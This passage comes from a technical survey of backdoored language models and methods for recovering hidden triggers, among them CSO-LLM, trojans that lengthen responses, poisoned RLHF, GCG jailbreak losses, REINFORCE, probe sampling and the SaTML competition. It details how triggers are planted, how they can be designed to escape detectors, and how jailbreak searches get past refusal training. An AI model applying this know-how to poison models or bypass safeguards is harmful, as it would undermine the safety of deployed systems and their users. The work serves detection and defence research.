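Their main demonstration uses Flan-T5-small, an open model from Google, fine-tuned on film reviews. They added "Tell me seriously" to 0.5% of the negative reviews and relabelled them as positive. The model then classified every negative test review containing the phrase as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 90.9%, compared with 92% for a clean model, so normal testing would hardly have raised suspicion.

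A natural score for this search is the class margin, which compares the probability of the correct answer with that of the answer the attacker wants. For a candidate phrase $z$ and a target class $t$, the average is

$$M_t(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(p(c_j \mid x_j, z) - p(t \mid x_j, z)\big).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the clean examples from outside the target class, each followed by the instruction, and $c_j$ is the correct answer for $x_j$. The value is 1 when the model is certain of the correct answer on every example and −1 when it is certain of the target answer on every example, so lower is better for the search.

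"Seriously" ranked only 830th by this measure. Its margin was 0.798, which corresponds to a probability of about 10% for "positive" if the two answers' probabilities add up to 1. The top-ranked token, "Effective", had a margin of 0.241, or about 38% for "positive". Ordinary positive words such as "loves" and "masterpiece" also rank near the top in a clean model. They score well because they suit the target class, so their high rank is not evidence of tampering.

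Longer phrases don't solve the problem. "Tell me seriously" worked almost perfectly, with a margin of −0.988, but ranked only 1,892nd among the triples. The best triple, which included "deeply", had a margin of −0.999. When thousands of phrases flip nearly every review, their margins barely differ.

The auditor could try to fix this by banning positive words from the search, but it is hard to decide which ones. When asked to classify single words, the poisoned model gives "seriously" at least a 98% chance of being positive, so a ban on words above some probability would probably remove the trigger word itself.

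Li and colleagues (2025) instead made the list using the model from before fine-tuning, which an auditor may not have. The list's length also depended heavily on the cutoff. Banning tokens with more than an 85% probability of "positive" removed 1,789 tokens, while a 65% cutoff removed 10,148, about a third of the vocabulary. The list still missed some positive words in other languages.

### Penalising movement towards the target class

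CSO-LLM keeps all these words in the search but gives them worse scores, based on the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing the text. On an imaginary map of the activations, positive reviews lie east of negative ones. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review moves it east, because it now reads more like a positive one. A planted trigger can move the review north instead, if the model learned from the poisoned data to classify reviews there as positive too. Penalising eastward movement therefore worsens the score of "magnificent" but leaves the trigger's effect mostly intact.

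The idea comes from work on image classifiers by Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) refers to searching at right angles to a class's normal features. They explain it with a linear classifier, which has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class and scores an input $y$ by the dot product $w_k \cdot y$. In some such classifiers, the weight vector of a clean class is a weighted sum of that class's training examples, so an input at right angles to all of those examples scores exactly zero for that class.

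The poisoned class's weight vector has an extra component from examples of another class with the trigger added. This component generally doesn't lie entirely within the span of the poisoned class's normal examples, so some input orthogonal to those examples still gets a positive score. In this linear case, the restriction reduces every clean class's score to zero, so only the poisoned class can score above zero. Real networks aren't linear, so Yang and colleagues use a penalty instead of a strict restriction.

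For language models, Li and colleagues define the penalty as

$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\cos\big(h_j(z)-h_j,\ h'_k-h_j\big),$$

where $h_j$ is the activation vector at the last token of $x_j$, taken from one chosen layer, and $h_j(z)$ is the same vector after the phrase is added. The vectors $h'_1,\dots,h'_m$ come from $m$ clean examples of the target class. The first difference is the movement that the phrase causes in a review's activations. The second is the direction from that review to an example of the target class. The penalty averages their cosine similarity over all pairs of examples, so it is highest for phrases that move reviews straight towards the target class.

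The search then minimises the combined score

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $\lambda = 50$, "seriously" rose from 830th to 2nd.

| Token | Margin $M$ | Penalty $C$ | $M + 50C$ | Rank by margin | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.371 | 0.368 | 18.8 | 3 | 4,350 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 0.213 | 11.1 | 5 | 724 |
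| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The published ranks don't quite match the published values, since "MUST" has a better combined score than "infectious" but a worse rank. This discrepancy is small compared with the drop from 1st to 2,354th for "Effective".

The penalty mostly determines the ranking here. The margin ranges from −1 to 1, so at a weight of 50, a penalty difference of more than 0.04 outweighs any difference in the margin. The first shortlist therefore consists mainly of tokens that move reviews in an unusual direction, and their success at flipping reviews matters less.

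The auditor also has to choose $\lambda$ and the layer without knowing the trigger. Li and colleagues make ten clean and ten poisoned copies of the suspect model, planting a two-token nonsense phrase as the trigger in the poisoned ones, and choose the settings that best separate the two groups. This works even if the suspect model already contains a backdoor, but it assumes that the attacker's trigger affects the activations in much the same way as the planted one.

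### How often it finds the phrase

Li and colleagues tested CSO-LLM on four models with up to 4 billion parameters, using two kinds of poisoning. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of other classes and changes their labels to the target class. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct.

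The largest model was Qwen3-4B, trained to sort questions into seven topics. There were ten poisoned models of each kind, which gave 30 trigger tokens to recover. The baselines included universal triggers, GBDA and two earlier trigger-inversion methods, DBS and PICCOLO.

| Method | Tokens recovered, clean-label | Tokens recovered, dirty-label |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Same search, older form of the penalty | 12 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
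| Same search, no penalty | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Universal triggers | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| PICCOLO | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| DBS | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| GBDA | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The measure counts tokens, not complete phrases, so recovering 25 of 30 means the search found all three words in between five and eight of the ten models. That is still far better than the results in the Trojan Detection Challenge, but the tasks were very different, because the challenge's targets were whole strings and CSO-LLM's were class labels.

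The first three rows are identical to those published for the same model on film reviews, so one of the two tables probably contains a copying mistake. On the other three models, whose results are more reliable, CSO-LLM recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 tokens in every test, and no other method recovered more than 18.

The penalty mattered less on Qwen3-4B when the trigger was the single rare token "mb". The search found "mb" in all ten models of each kind, with or without the penalty. On film reviews with the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, CSO-LLM found "mb" in 37 of 40 models, but the search without a penalty found it in only one. Film reviews are probably harder because so many ordinary words express a positive opinion.

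To decide whether a model is poisoned, CSO-LLM runs the search for every class and checks whether the best phrases for one class have an unusually large margin in its favour. On the topic task, it flagged 19 of the 20 Qwen3-4B models poisoned with "Tell me seriously" and named the correct target class. It also flagged one of ten clean models. Without the penalty, the search flagged all ten clean models and never identified the correct class in a poisoned one.

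### What the search costs in practice

On a single A100 data-centre GPU, the full search took 1,400 minutes for Qwen3-0.6B on film reviews. That is over 23 hours for a small model with only two classes. Universal triggers took 75 minutes, PICCOLO 60, GBDA 20 and DBS 8.

The extra computation doesn't explain the better results, though. The version without a penalty runs the same kind of search with the same number of candidates, but it recovered few of the three-word trigger's tokens. The competing methods also score phrases mainly on producing the target answer, so giving them more time might just turn up more words like "Effective".

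Li and colleagues also built a much faster version that uses soft tokens, the unrestricted vectors described in the previous section. It adds one vector at a time and adjusts each by gradient descent for 200 steps. This version took 20 minutes and detected poisoned models nearly as well, but it doesn't recover the words of the phrase. A sensible approach would be to run the fast version first and search for the words only in the models and classes it flags.

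### Triggers that lengthen responses

In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to models that write free text. The attack makes a model write too much, which costs the user money because providers charge per output token. They trained models to write short or long summaries on request, then poisoned 2% of the requests for short ones. When the instruction included "Tell me seriously", summaries of legal cases became about seven times as long. The summaries were still accurate, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

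There is no target class here, so the search needs a different score. It replaces the margin with the average increase in length:

$$\Delta L(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\ell_j(z)-\ell_j\big),$$

where $\ell_j(z)$ is the number of tokens in the summary of document $j$ when the phrase is present, and $\ell_j$ is the length of a short reference summary. The search maximises $\Delta L(z) - \lambda C(z)$. The penalty $C$ now measures movement from the activations for a short-summary request towards those for a long-summary request.

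When tokens are ranked by added length alone, the top ones include "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed", which are plain instructions to write a longer summary and also lengthen summaries from clean models. In one poisoned model, "seriously" ranked 150th on news articles. It added 221 tokens on average, against 240 for "Expanded", but its penalty was 0.073 instead of 0.124. With $\lambda = 500$, their combined scores are about 185 and 178, and "seriously" rose to 7th. Unrelated tokens such as "Csv" and "Printable" still ranked above it, so a search that kept only five candidates would have dropped it.

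With the penalty, the search recovered 24 to 30 of the 30 trigger tokens across four models and two datasets, compared with 7 to 19 without it. It flagged at least eight of every ten poisoned models, but also up to three of ten clean ones. Without the penalty, it flagged at least seven of ten clean models.

The researchers also trained models to respond to the trigger "Briefly summarize the above text" with a long summary. Synonyms for "briefly" produced long summaries too, so an honest user could easily set off the attack by accident. The search recovered 14 to 19 of the 20 trigger tokens, while the version without a penalty recovered none.

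Recovering the phrase made the models easy to repair. Li and colleagues added the recovered phrase to a few hundred clean examples, left the correct summaries unchanged, and briefly retrained the models. After that, the real triggers "seriously" and "Tell me seriously" lengthened summaries by at most 14%.

Each test in this search requires the model to write summaries instead of a single token, so the researchers reduced $N$ to 10. Finding a three-token phrase takes about 51 scans of 7 to 20 minutes each, or 6 to 17 hours on one GPU. Choosing the settings takes longer because it requires a two-token search on each of ten test copies, which adds another 210 scans.

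### Tokens that only work in company

Adding tokens greedily can find a trigger only if some part of it scores well without the rest. Planted triggers often meet this condition. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that most trigger fragments tested on two poisoned chat models kept a good part of the full trigger's effect, although a few lost most of it.

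An attacker can deliberately break the condition with the composite triggers described earlier, because, as *LoRAScan* (2026) notes, incomplete combinations look harmless. Suppose a trigger consists of two tokens that have no effect separately. The first step would keep either token only by luck, with a probability of about 0.07% that at least one is among the 20 kept. To be sure of finding the pair, the search would have to test all 3.4 billion pairs, which would take 39 days at 1,000 tests a second. If the trigger had a third such token, testing every combination would be infeasible.

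Some ordinary triggers could cause the same problem. For example, those in the poisoned Llama models mentioned earlier mostly needed several of the trigger's tokens at once. A search can still succeed if one token has a weak effect on its own that puts it on the shortlist, but this isn't guaranteed.

It is hard to know how often the search would fail in practice, because most of the evidence comes from a single phrase. "Tell me seriously" is the only neutral multi-word trigger in the main tests of all three papers by Li and colleagues. One of its words has a strong effect on its own, which is what a greedy search needs. Testing many different phrases, including some whose words have little effect separately, would show much more about the method than testing more models with the same trigger.

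### A trigger designed to escape

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that it ranks lower. Li and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-0.6B, with "positive" as the target answer, by planting positive words, which the penalty marks down as innocent. CSO-LLM still detected the single word "magnificent" in all ten models. But when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", neither the full search nor the fast version detected it in any of the ten.

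Li and colleagues reply that this attack gives up much of what makes a backdoor dangerous. The planted behaviour spread to other positive words, so the trigger was no longer specific. When they replaced the trigger with each of 20 other words, such as "outstanding" and "delightful", the median word flipped 42% of negative reviews and the most effective flipped 73%. In models poisoned with "Tell me seriously", the corresponding figures were 13% and 34%.

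They also point out that the trigger is easy to filter, because a glowing phrase looks out of place in a negative review. ONION, an existing filter that removes unlikely words from inputs, caught both words and reduced accuracy on clean reviews by only 4%. It missed "Tell me seriously", so the two defences complement each other.

This is a good argument for using both, but it weakens the case for using CSO-LLM to certify a model before use. A buyer whose model passes the audit would still need to filter every input. The test also covered only two strongly positive triggers, and an attacker might find a milder phrase that is positive enough to evade the search but ordinary enough to get past the filter.

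## Choosing the score and cheaper stand-ins for it

CSO-LLM succeeded because of its score rather than extra testing. A searcher usually wants a behaviour, such as an overlong summary or an answer to a request the model should refuse. But the search needs a score it can compute thousands of times, and a good score doesn't guarantee the behaviour.

In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won one track of the competition, explain why they didn't score the behaviour directly. Judging a behaviour requires the model to generate many tokens, which is slow, and gradients can't pass through generation because each step picks a discrete token. Success is also all or nothing, so a phrase can get much closer to working without changing the answer, and the search gets no sign of progress.

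### When the target loss misleads

The target loss avoids both problems. The searcher chooses a target output in advance, often just the opening words of the desired answer. A single forward pass gives the probability of every token in that output, and the loss is smooth enough to have a useful gradient.

This works well when the output is itself the behaviour, as with a classifier's label or the exact strings in the challenge. In a longer answer, the opening is only weak evidence of what follows. Straznickas and colleagues saw Llama 2 models begin with the required words, then add that they were only kidding. Some started the task and refused partway through. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which GCG raised the probability of the fixed opening above 60%, but the model still completed the answer harmlessly.

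The target loss can also miss phrases that work, because a model may show the behaviour without using the target wording. In one run on Llama 3 8B, the model's most likely answer showed the behaviour after 17 steps, although the target loss had fallen only slightly by then and rose again afterwards.

Geisler and colleagues call a score consistent if a better value always means a stronger result. With an inconsistent score, even a search that finds the best possible value can return a phrase that fails. This is a serious problem for robustness testing, because the failure makes the model look safer than it is.

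### Putting more weight on the weakest token

The target loss isn't ideal even when the target is an exact string. A model that always writes its most likely next token will miss the target if any target token isn't the most likely one at its position. Suppose the target has four tokens, and the search compares phrases P and Q.

| Phrase | Probabilities of the target tokens | Target loss | Mellowmax loss, $\omega = 1$ |
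|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.10 | 2.33 | 1.18 |
| Q | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 2.39 | 0.60 |

P has the lower target loss, but the model will probably write something else as the fourth token. Q makes every target token more likely than all the alternatives combined, so the model writes the whole string.

Straznickas and colleagues therefore replaced the sum of the token losses with a function called mellowmax:

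$$\mathrm{mm}_\omega(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n) = \frac{1}{\omega}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega \ell_i}\right), \qquad \ell_i = -\log p(y_i \mid x, z, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

This is nearly the average of the token losses when $\omega$ is close to zero, and nearly the largest of them when $\omega$ is large. Each token's share of the gradient is proportional to $e^{\omega \ell_i}$. For phrase P with $\omega = 1$, the fourth token gets 77% of the weight, compared with 25% in an ordinary average.

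The team reports that this loss improved its search dramatically. It probably did help a lot, but the team gives no separate figure for it. The average time to force a string on one A100 GPU fell from 120 seconds to 17, which the team credits to tuning GCG's settings.

A better loss didn't help anyone find the planted phrases. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the planted triggers to see whether it would move away. In the final version of the smaller competition model, it stayed at only about a third of them, and 50 steps lowered the loss by 30%. In an earlier version, it stayed at 5.5% of them, and the loss fell by 70%. Most planted phrases therefore had lower-loss phrases nearby, and a search that minimised this loss more effectively would only move further away from the planted ones.

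The team also found, unexpectedly, that starting from a known trigger for one target string made it much faster to find a phrase for an unrelated target, sometimes in one to three steps. They couldn't explain why, but an auditor who has recovered one trigger could try starting from it to find others.

### Scoring the model's own answers

Geisler and colleagues return to scoring the behaviour itself. They let the model answer and use a second language model, the judge, to give each answer $y$ a score $R(y)$ between 0 and 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour. The search then maximises the expected score,

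$$J(z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[R(y)\big].$$

If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, $J(z)$ is the probability that the model shows the behaviour, whatever words it uses.

To get a gradient, they use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method from 1992. It relies on the identity

$$\nabla J(z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x, z)\big].$$

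The gradient on the right only involves the probability of an answer that the model has already written, so the search can compute it just as it would for a fixed target. It does this for $K$ answers and gives answer $i$ the weight

$$w_i = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j),$$

which is how far its score exceeds the average of the others. If three answers score 1, 0 and 0, their weights are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The search then looks for swaps that make the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. If every answer scores 0, the weights are all zero and give no direction, so Geisler and colleagues add a small constant that pushes the search away from all of them.

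The target loss is a special case in which the only answer is the fixed target and its score is always 1.

Early in a search, the model rarely shows the behaviour, so random answers are mostly uninformative. Geisler and colleagues therefore use up to four answers: the fixed target, a random answer, the model's most likely answer, and an earlier answer that showed the behaviour. This biases the estimate but makes the search much more effective. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on 35% of requests with the fixed target alone. Adding a random answer made almost no difference. Adding an earlier successful answer raised the rate to 56%, and adding the most likely answer as well raised it to 73%.

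REINFORCE also raised GCG's success on the four other models tested, for example from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. On a version of Llama 3 with an extra defence, it raised success from 2% to 23%, so testing with only the target loss would have made that defence look nearly perfect.

The drawback is the time per step, which Geisler and colleagues measured on an H100 GPU.

| Score | Writing answers | Gradient | Judging answers | Testing 512 candidates | Whole step |
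|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target loss | none | 0.1 s | none | 1.2 s | 1.3 s |
| REINFORCE, short answers | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 1.7 s | 2.6 s |
| REINFORCE, long answers | 3.4 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | 8.9 s | 13.2 s |

Most of the extra time is spent testing candidates, because each test computes the probability of several answers of up to 128 tokens instead of one target of about 26. The judge adds little. In a longer experiment, the average step took 9.4 times as long as in ordinary GCG, but REINFORCE still reached higher success rates on Llama 3 8B for most running times.

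Geisler and colleagues also tried replacing the gradient shortlist with random swaps and using REINFORCE only to choose among them. This search beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. Choosing well among the candidates seems to matter more than starting with a good shortlist, which is encouraging for methods that build the shortlist from rough approximations.

### Averaging over more prompts

When a search for a universal trigger averages the score over only a few prompts, it may find tokens that suit the wording of those prompts but fail on others. Adding prompts reduces this risk but multiplies the forward passes. With 25 prompts, GCG's 512 tests per step require 12,800 forward passes. At 1,000 passes a second, a 500-step run takes 1.8 hours, compared with about four minutes with one prompt. The random error in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving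 it takes four times as many prompts.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*. When they optimised a separate phrase for each request, 69% of the phrases worked. A single phrase optimised on several requests worked on 88% of those requests and 84% of new ones, so it had hardly overfitted.

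Surprisingly, one shared phrase did better than phrases tailored to each request. Perhaps averaging across requests steers the search away from tokens that help on one request but don't lead to a successful phrase. The advantage may not be general, though, since nearly every phrase worked on Vicuna, whether shared or tailored. The researchers also counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

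### How a search exploits a stand-in's errors

All of these scores require many runs of the target model. A stand-in is a quicker calculation that predicts which phrases would score well. It only needs to put the phrases in roughly the same order as the real scores would, so a stand-in that overestimates every loss by 2 still leads to the same choice of phrase.

Uneven errors are more harmful because searching for the lowest value tends to turn up phrases whose loss the stand-in badly underestimates. Here is an example with five phrases.

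| Phrase | True loss | Stand-in's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| B | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| C | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| D | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| E | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The estimates are within 0.2 of the true values for four of the five phrases, but the search picks D, the second-worst phrase, because of the one large error. Adding candidates makes this kind of mistake more likely. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the most favourable error among five candidates is typically about 1.2 standard deviations from the average, compared with about 3 among 512.

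The search can correct for this by rechecking the most promising phrases with the true loss. If it rechecks the two with the lowest estimates, D and A, it correctly picks A. But rechecking doesn't help if a good phrase never makes the shortlist. If the stand-in had estimated A's loss at 3.0, the search would have rechecked D and B and picked B.

A search can also exploit a judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues used one judge to guide a version of projected gradient descent with REINFORCE, then had a different judge evaluate the same answers. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the success rate was 96% under the first judge and 70% under the second. When the search used the target loss instead, which didn't depend on either judge, the rates were 66% and 58%. The wider gap with REINFORCE suggests that the search had partly exploited the first judge's mistakes.

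The GCG results above may be somewhat too high because the same judge guided the search and measured its success. But sharing a judge doesn't explain all of the improvement. With separate judges, REINFORCE still raised the success rate of projected gradient descent on all five models, though only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

### A small model that screens the candidates

Most of GCG's time goes on testing 512 candidates at each step. In probe sampling, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, a much smaller draft model does most of this work. Their main draft model was GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the target model. Each step works as follows:

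1. GCG proposes 512 phrases as usual.
2. The draft model computes the loss of all 512, while the target model computes the loss of 32 chosen at random. These 32 are the probe set.
3. The search compares how the two models rank the probe set and calculates an agreement score $\alpha$.
4. It keeps the $(1-\alpha) \times 512/8$ phrases with the lowest loss on the draft model.
5. The target model tests these, and the search takes the best phrase that the target model has tested, including those in the probe set.

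The agreement score is based on $d_i$, the difference between the two ranks of phrase $i$ in a probe set of $k$ phrases:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{3\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_k^2)}{k^3 - k}.$$

The more the two models agree, the fewer phrases get the full test. With GPT-2, the average agreement was 0.45, which leaves about 35 phrases. Including the probe set, the search tests 67 phrases on the target model instead of 512.

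On Llama-2-7B-Chat, probe sampling cut the time per step from 9.2 seconds to 2.6, a speed-up of 3.5 times. The paper's headline speed-up of 5.6 times also includes simulated annealing, a separate technique that gave a speed-up of 3.4 times by itself. Probe sampling also made AutoPrompt 1.8 times as fast, while its accuracy on film reviews fell only from 91.4% to 90.6%.

The success rate on Llama 2 rose from 69% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the draft model's errors add useful randomness to a search that is otherwise too greedy. The improvement was smaller on the random target strings in *Claudini*, where the method's average loss was 4.10, compared with 4.43 for GCG at equal compute.

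The researchers compared draft models on a separate set of 100 requests and did not find that those agreeing more with the target model worked better, although one would expect them to.

| Draft model | Parameters | Average agreement | Success rate | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GCG) | – | – | 66% | 9.2 s |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.45 | 85% | 2.6 s |
| Flan-T5 | 248 million | 0.61 | 57% | 3.9 s |
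| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 0.52 | 72% | 3.4 s (two GPUs) |
| Sheared-LLaMA | 1.3 billion | 0.35 | 91% | 3.9 s (two GPUs) |

Flan-T5 had the highest agreement and the worst results, while Sheared-LLaMA had the lowest agreement and the best results. This may be partly because high agreement leaves fewer phrases to test, about 25 for Flan-T5 and 42 for Sheared-LLaMA. The agreement score also weights the whole ranking equally, while the search only needs the best phrases to reach the shortlist. Sheared-LLaMA may be better at identifying those phrases because it is a cut-down version of Llama 2.

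The printed formula has a 3 where Spearman's rank correlation, on which it is based, has a 6. With the 3, unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average, so GPT-2's score of 0.45 would be no better than chance. The paper's pseudocode specifies a Spearman correlation, for which 0.45 is moderate agreement. If the experiments used the printed formula, the speed-up would have come largely from testing fewer phrases rather than from the draft model's rankings.

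### Predicting the gradient

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* speeds up a different part of the step by avoiding GCG's backward pass. It estimates the gradient from $h$, the activations in one of the model's middle layers, using a linear formula:

$$\hat{g} = Ah + b.$$

To fit $A$ and $b$ for the HarmBench test, the researchers ran GCG on 80 prompts, saved the phrase at each step and added variants with one token changed. This gave 16,640 examples, each with its true gradient. They scaled every token's gradient to the same length, since only its direction affects how candidates rank at that position. The search then uses $\hat{g}$ to build the shortlist but still chooses among the candidates by their exact loss.

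| Model | Success, true gradient | Success, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |

The differences are well within the margin of error, and the search processed 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second. That speed-up is larger than expected from the timings by Geisler and colleagues, in which the gradient took 0.1 of the 1.3 seconds in an ordinary GCG step. Removing the gradient entirely from such a step would make the search only about 8% faster. The gradient must have taken a much larger share of the time in the experiments that sped up by 1.5 to 3 times, and a search that tests 512 candidates per step would probably gain less.

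It is also unclear how good the predicted gradients need to be. The paper compares them with completely random phrases, which did much worse on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-2-7B but involved no search. A better comparison would be with a search that proposes random swaps and chooses among them by exact loss, since the REINFORCE experiments showed that a good final test can make up for a poor shortlist.

The paper's other experiments show why the exact recheck matters. Its headline result, a 532% increase in successful attacks per second, comes from shifting the input embeddings directly in the predicted direction, with no recheck. On Qwen3-4B, this cut the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8%. With ten steps, the success rate was 35.6% for true gradients but only 3.9% for predicted ones, probably because the errors built up from step to step.

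The predictor also needs refitting for each new model or objective, and possibly for new kinds of prompts. Each of the 16,640 training examples requires a true gradient, while the 320 test searches, at 25 steps each, saved only 8,000 backward passes. The method therefore makes most sense for someone who plans to run many similar searches on the same model.

### A generator that proposes triggers

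Probe sampling and gradient prediction speed up a search that changes one token at a time. A trained generator can instead propose whole triggers. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a generator to remove backdoors from BERT text classifiers. The defender has the poisoned training data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned, which label the attacker wants or what the trigger is.

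The method first trains a classifier on the data and finds the examples on which its confidence varies most early in training. Poisoned examples tend to be among them, so the most common label in this group is probably the attacker's target. The generator, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then looks for a trigger:

1. It reads examples with the target label and suggests a suspicious pattern.
2. It adds that pattern to examples with other labels.
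3. The classifier processes the altered examples, and its loss on the target label shows how well the pattern works.
4. The generator uses this feedback to revise its own instructions and tries again.

The "training" takes little computation because it changes only the generator's prompt, not its weights. In one case, the generator flagged the planted token "cf" in the first round and confirmed by the third that adding it changed the classifier's answer. The whole exchange took 3,607 tokens.

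Once the generator has a working pattern, the defender adds it to the training texts, keeps the original labels and retrains the classifier. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, this reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. The best competing defence reduced it to 28.0%. Average accuracy on clean text fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.3%.

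The generator has to propose patterns that the classifier responds to, and the feedback tests whether they do. On one dataset, removing the feedback raised the success rate of a planted sentence from 7.8% to about 66%, so the generator's first proposals were often not good enough.

This approach doesn't require the trigger to be a fixed phrase. Two of the four attacks used a biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure, which a search over token sequences isn't designed to find. But Zhang and colleagues gave the generator far more help than most auditors have. In the main tests, 20% of the training examples were poisoned, so the generator could encounter the trigger many times before testing anything. An auditor with only the finished model would need another source of clues.

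## Reward-model scores and embedding shortlists in the 2024 backdoor competition

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition held alongside SaTML, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organisers gave entrants five poisoned models that all came from the same original model. By comparing the five, entrants could see which tokens each trigger probably contained.

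Each model was a version of Meta's Llama-2 7B that the organisers had trained to refuse harmful requests, and each contained a different planted trigger. If a user added the trigger to the end of a harmful request, the model complied. For each model, entrants had to find a phrase of 5 to 15 tokens that had this effect on any request.

### How the triggers got into the models

Rando and Tramèr (2023) introduced the poisoning method in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. It targets reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

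A dishonest annotator can add a trigger to some harmful requests and mark the more harmful answer as the better one. The reward model then learns to score harmful answers higher when the trigger is present, and training on those scores teaches the chat model to give harmful answers to triggered requests.

When Rando and Tramèr poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons, the reward model's accuracy on requests with the trigger fell from 73.3% to 42.5%. They had to poison about 5% of the data before the chat model learned the backdoor behaviour.

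The competition organisers poisoned 25% of the 42,000 training examples, or about 10,500, to make sure that all five triggers worked well. This probably also made the triggers easier to find, since a token that appears in thousands of extra requests has more chances to change the model.

### Scoring a phrase by the answers it produces

Entrants also received a separate reward model, which the organisers had trained on the same data without the poison. It reads a question and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for safer answers. A phrase's score is the mean reward of the answers it produces:

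$$S(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r\big(x_j, f(x_j, z)\big).$$

Here $f(x_j, z)$ is the answer that the poisoned model writes when the phrase $z$ follows the question $x_j$, and $r$ is the reward, where lower is better for the search. A team's final score was the sum of $S$ over the five models, computed on 2,300 questions that no entrant had seen.

The reward model receives the question without the phrase, so a phrase can't get a low score by confusing the reward model directly. The rules also banned phrases that contained instructions or made the model write the same harmful text every time.

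This score measures the behaviour itself, so it avoids the problem of a model that begins with the target words and then refuses. But each test is slow, because the poisoned model has to generate its answers one token at a time before the reward model can score them. If the answers average 50 tokens, testing one phrase on the 500 validation questions means generating 25,000 tokens and running the reward model 500 times. Computing the target loss would take only 500 forward passes.

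The score also provides no gradient for the phrase, because gradients can't pass through the written answers. REINFORCE can estimate one, but Geisler and colleagues didn't publish their version for trigger searches until 2025.

### Random search

A search can still make progress by trying changes and keeping those that help. The winning team, TML from the Swiss university EPFL, used random search:

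1. Start with a phrase of random tokens.
2. Replace one token, chosen at random, with another random token.
3. Measure the mean reward. Keep the new phrase if the reward is lower, and otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Repeat.

Testing random single-token swaps is simple and requires only the score, but most swaps don't improve the phrase. Llama 2 has 32,001 tokens, so a five-token phrase has about 160,000 possible single-token swaps. If only ten of them improved the phrase, finding one would take about 16,000 tests on average, or more than four hours at one test per second.

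If the search only had to consider 50 tokens, there would be 250 swaps. If those still included the same ten useful swaps, finding one would take about 25 tests. Random search is therefore practical if the searcher has a good shortlist.

### The winning team's shortlist

TML reasoned that the trigger's tokens had appeared unusually often in training, so their embeddings should have moved unusually far. All five models started from the same embeddings, so the team could compare them token by token. For models $r$ and $s$, the distance for token $i$ is

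$$d_i^{rs} = \lVert e_i^r - e_i^s \rVert,$$

where $e_i^r$ is the token's embedding in model $r$.

A large distance shows that the token moved in at least one of the two models, but not which one. To find the tokens that had moved in model 4, for example, TML compared that model with each of the other four, listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances each time, and kept only the tokens on all four lists. This filter should keep tokens from model 4's trigger and remove those from model 3's trigger, which should stand out only in the comparison with model 3.

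This left between 33 and 62 tokens for models 2 to 5. Four unrelated lists of 1,000 tokens would share only 0.03 tokens on average, but these lists are related because each involves the same model's embeddings. Any token that moved far in that model, for whatever reason, will tend to appear on all four. Most tokens on the shortlists can't have been part of a trigger, since a trigger contained at most 15 tokens.

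The saving is still enormous.

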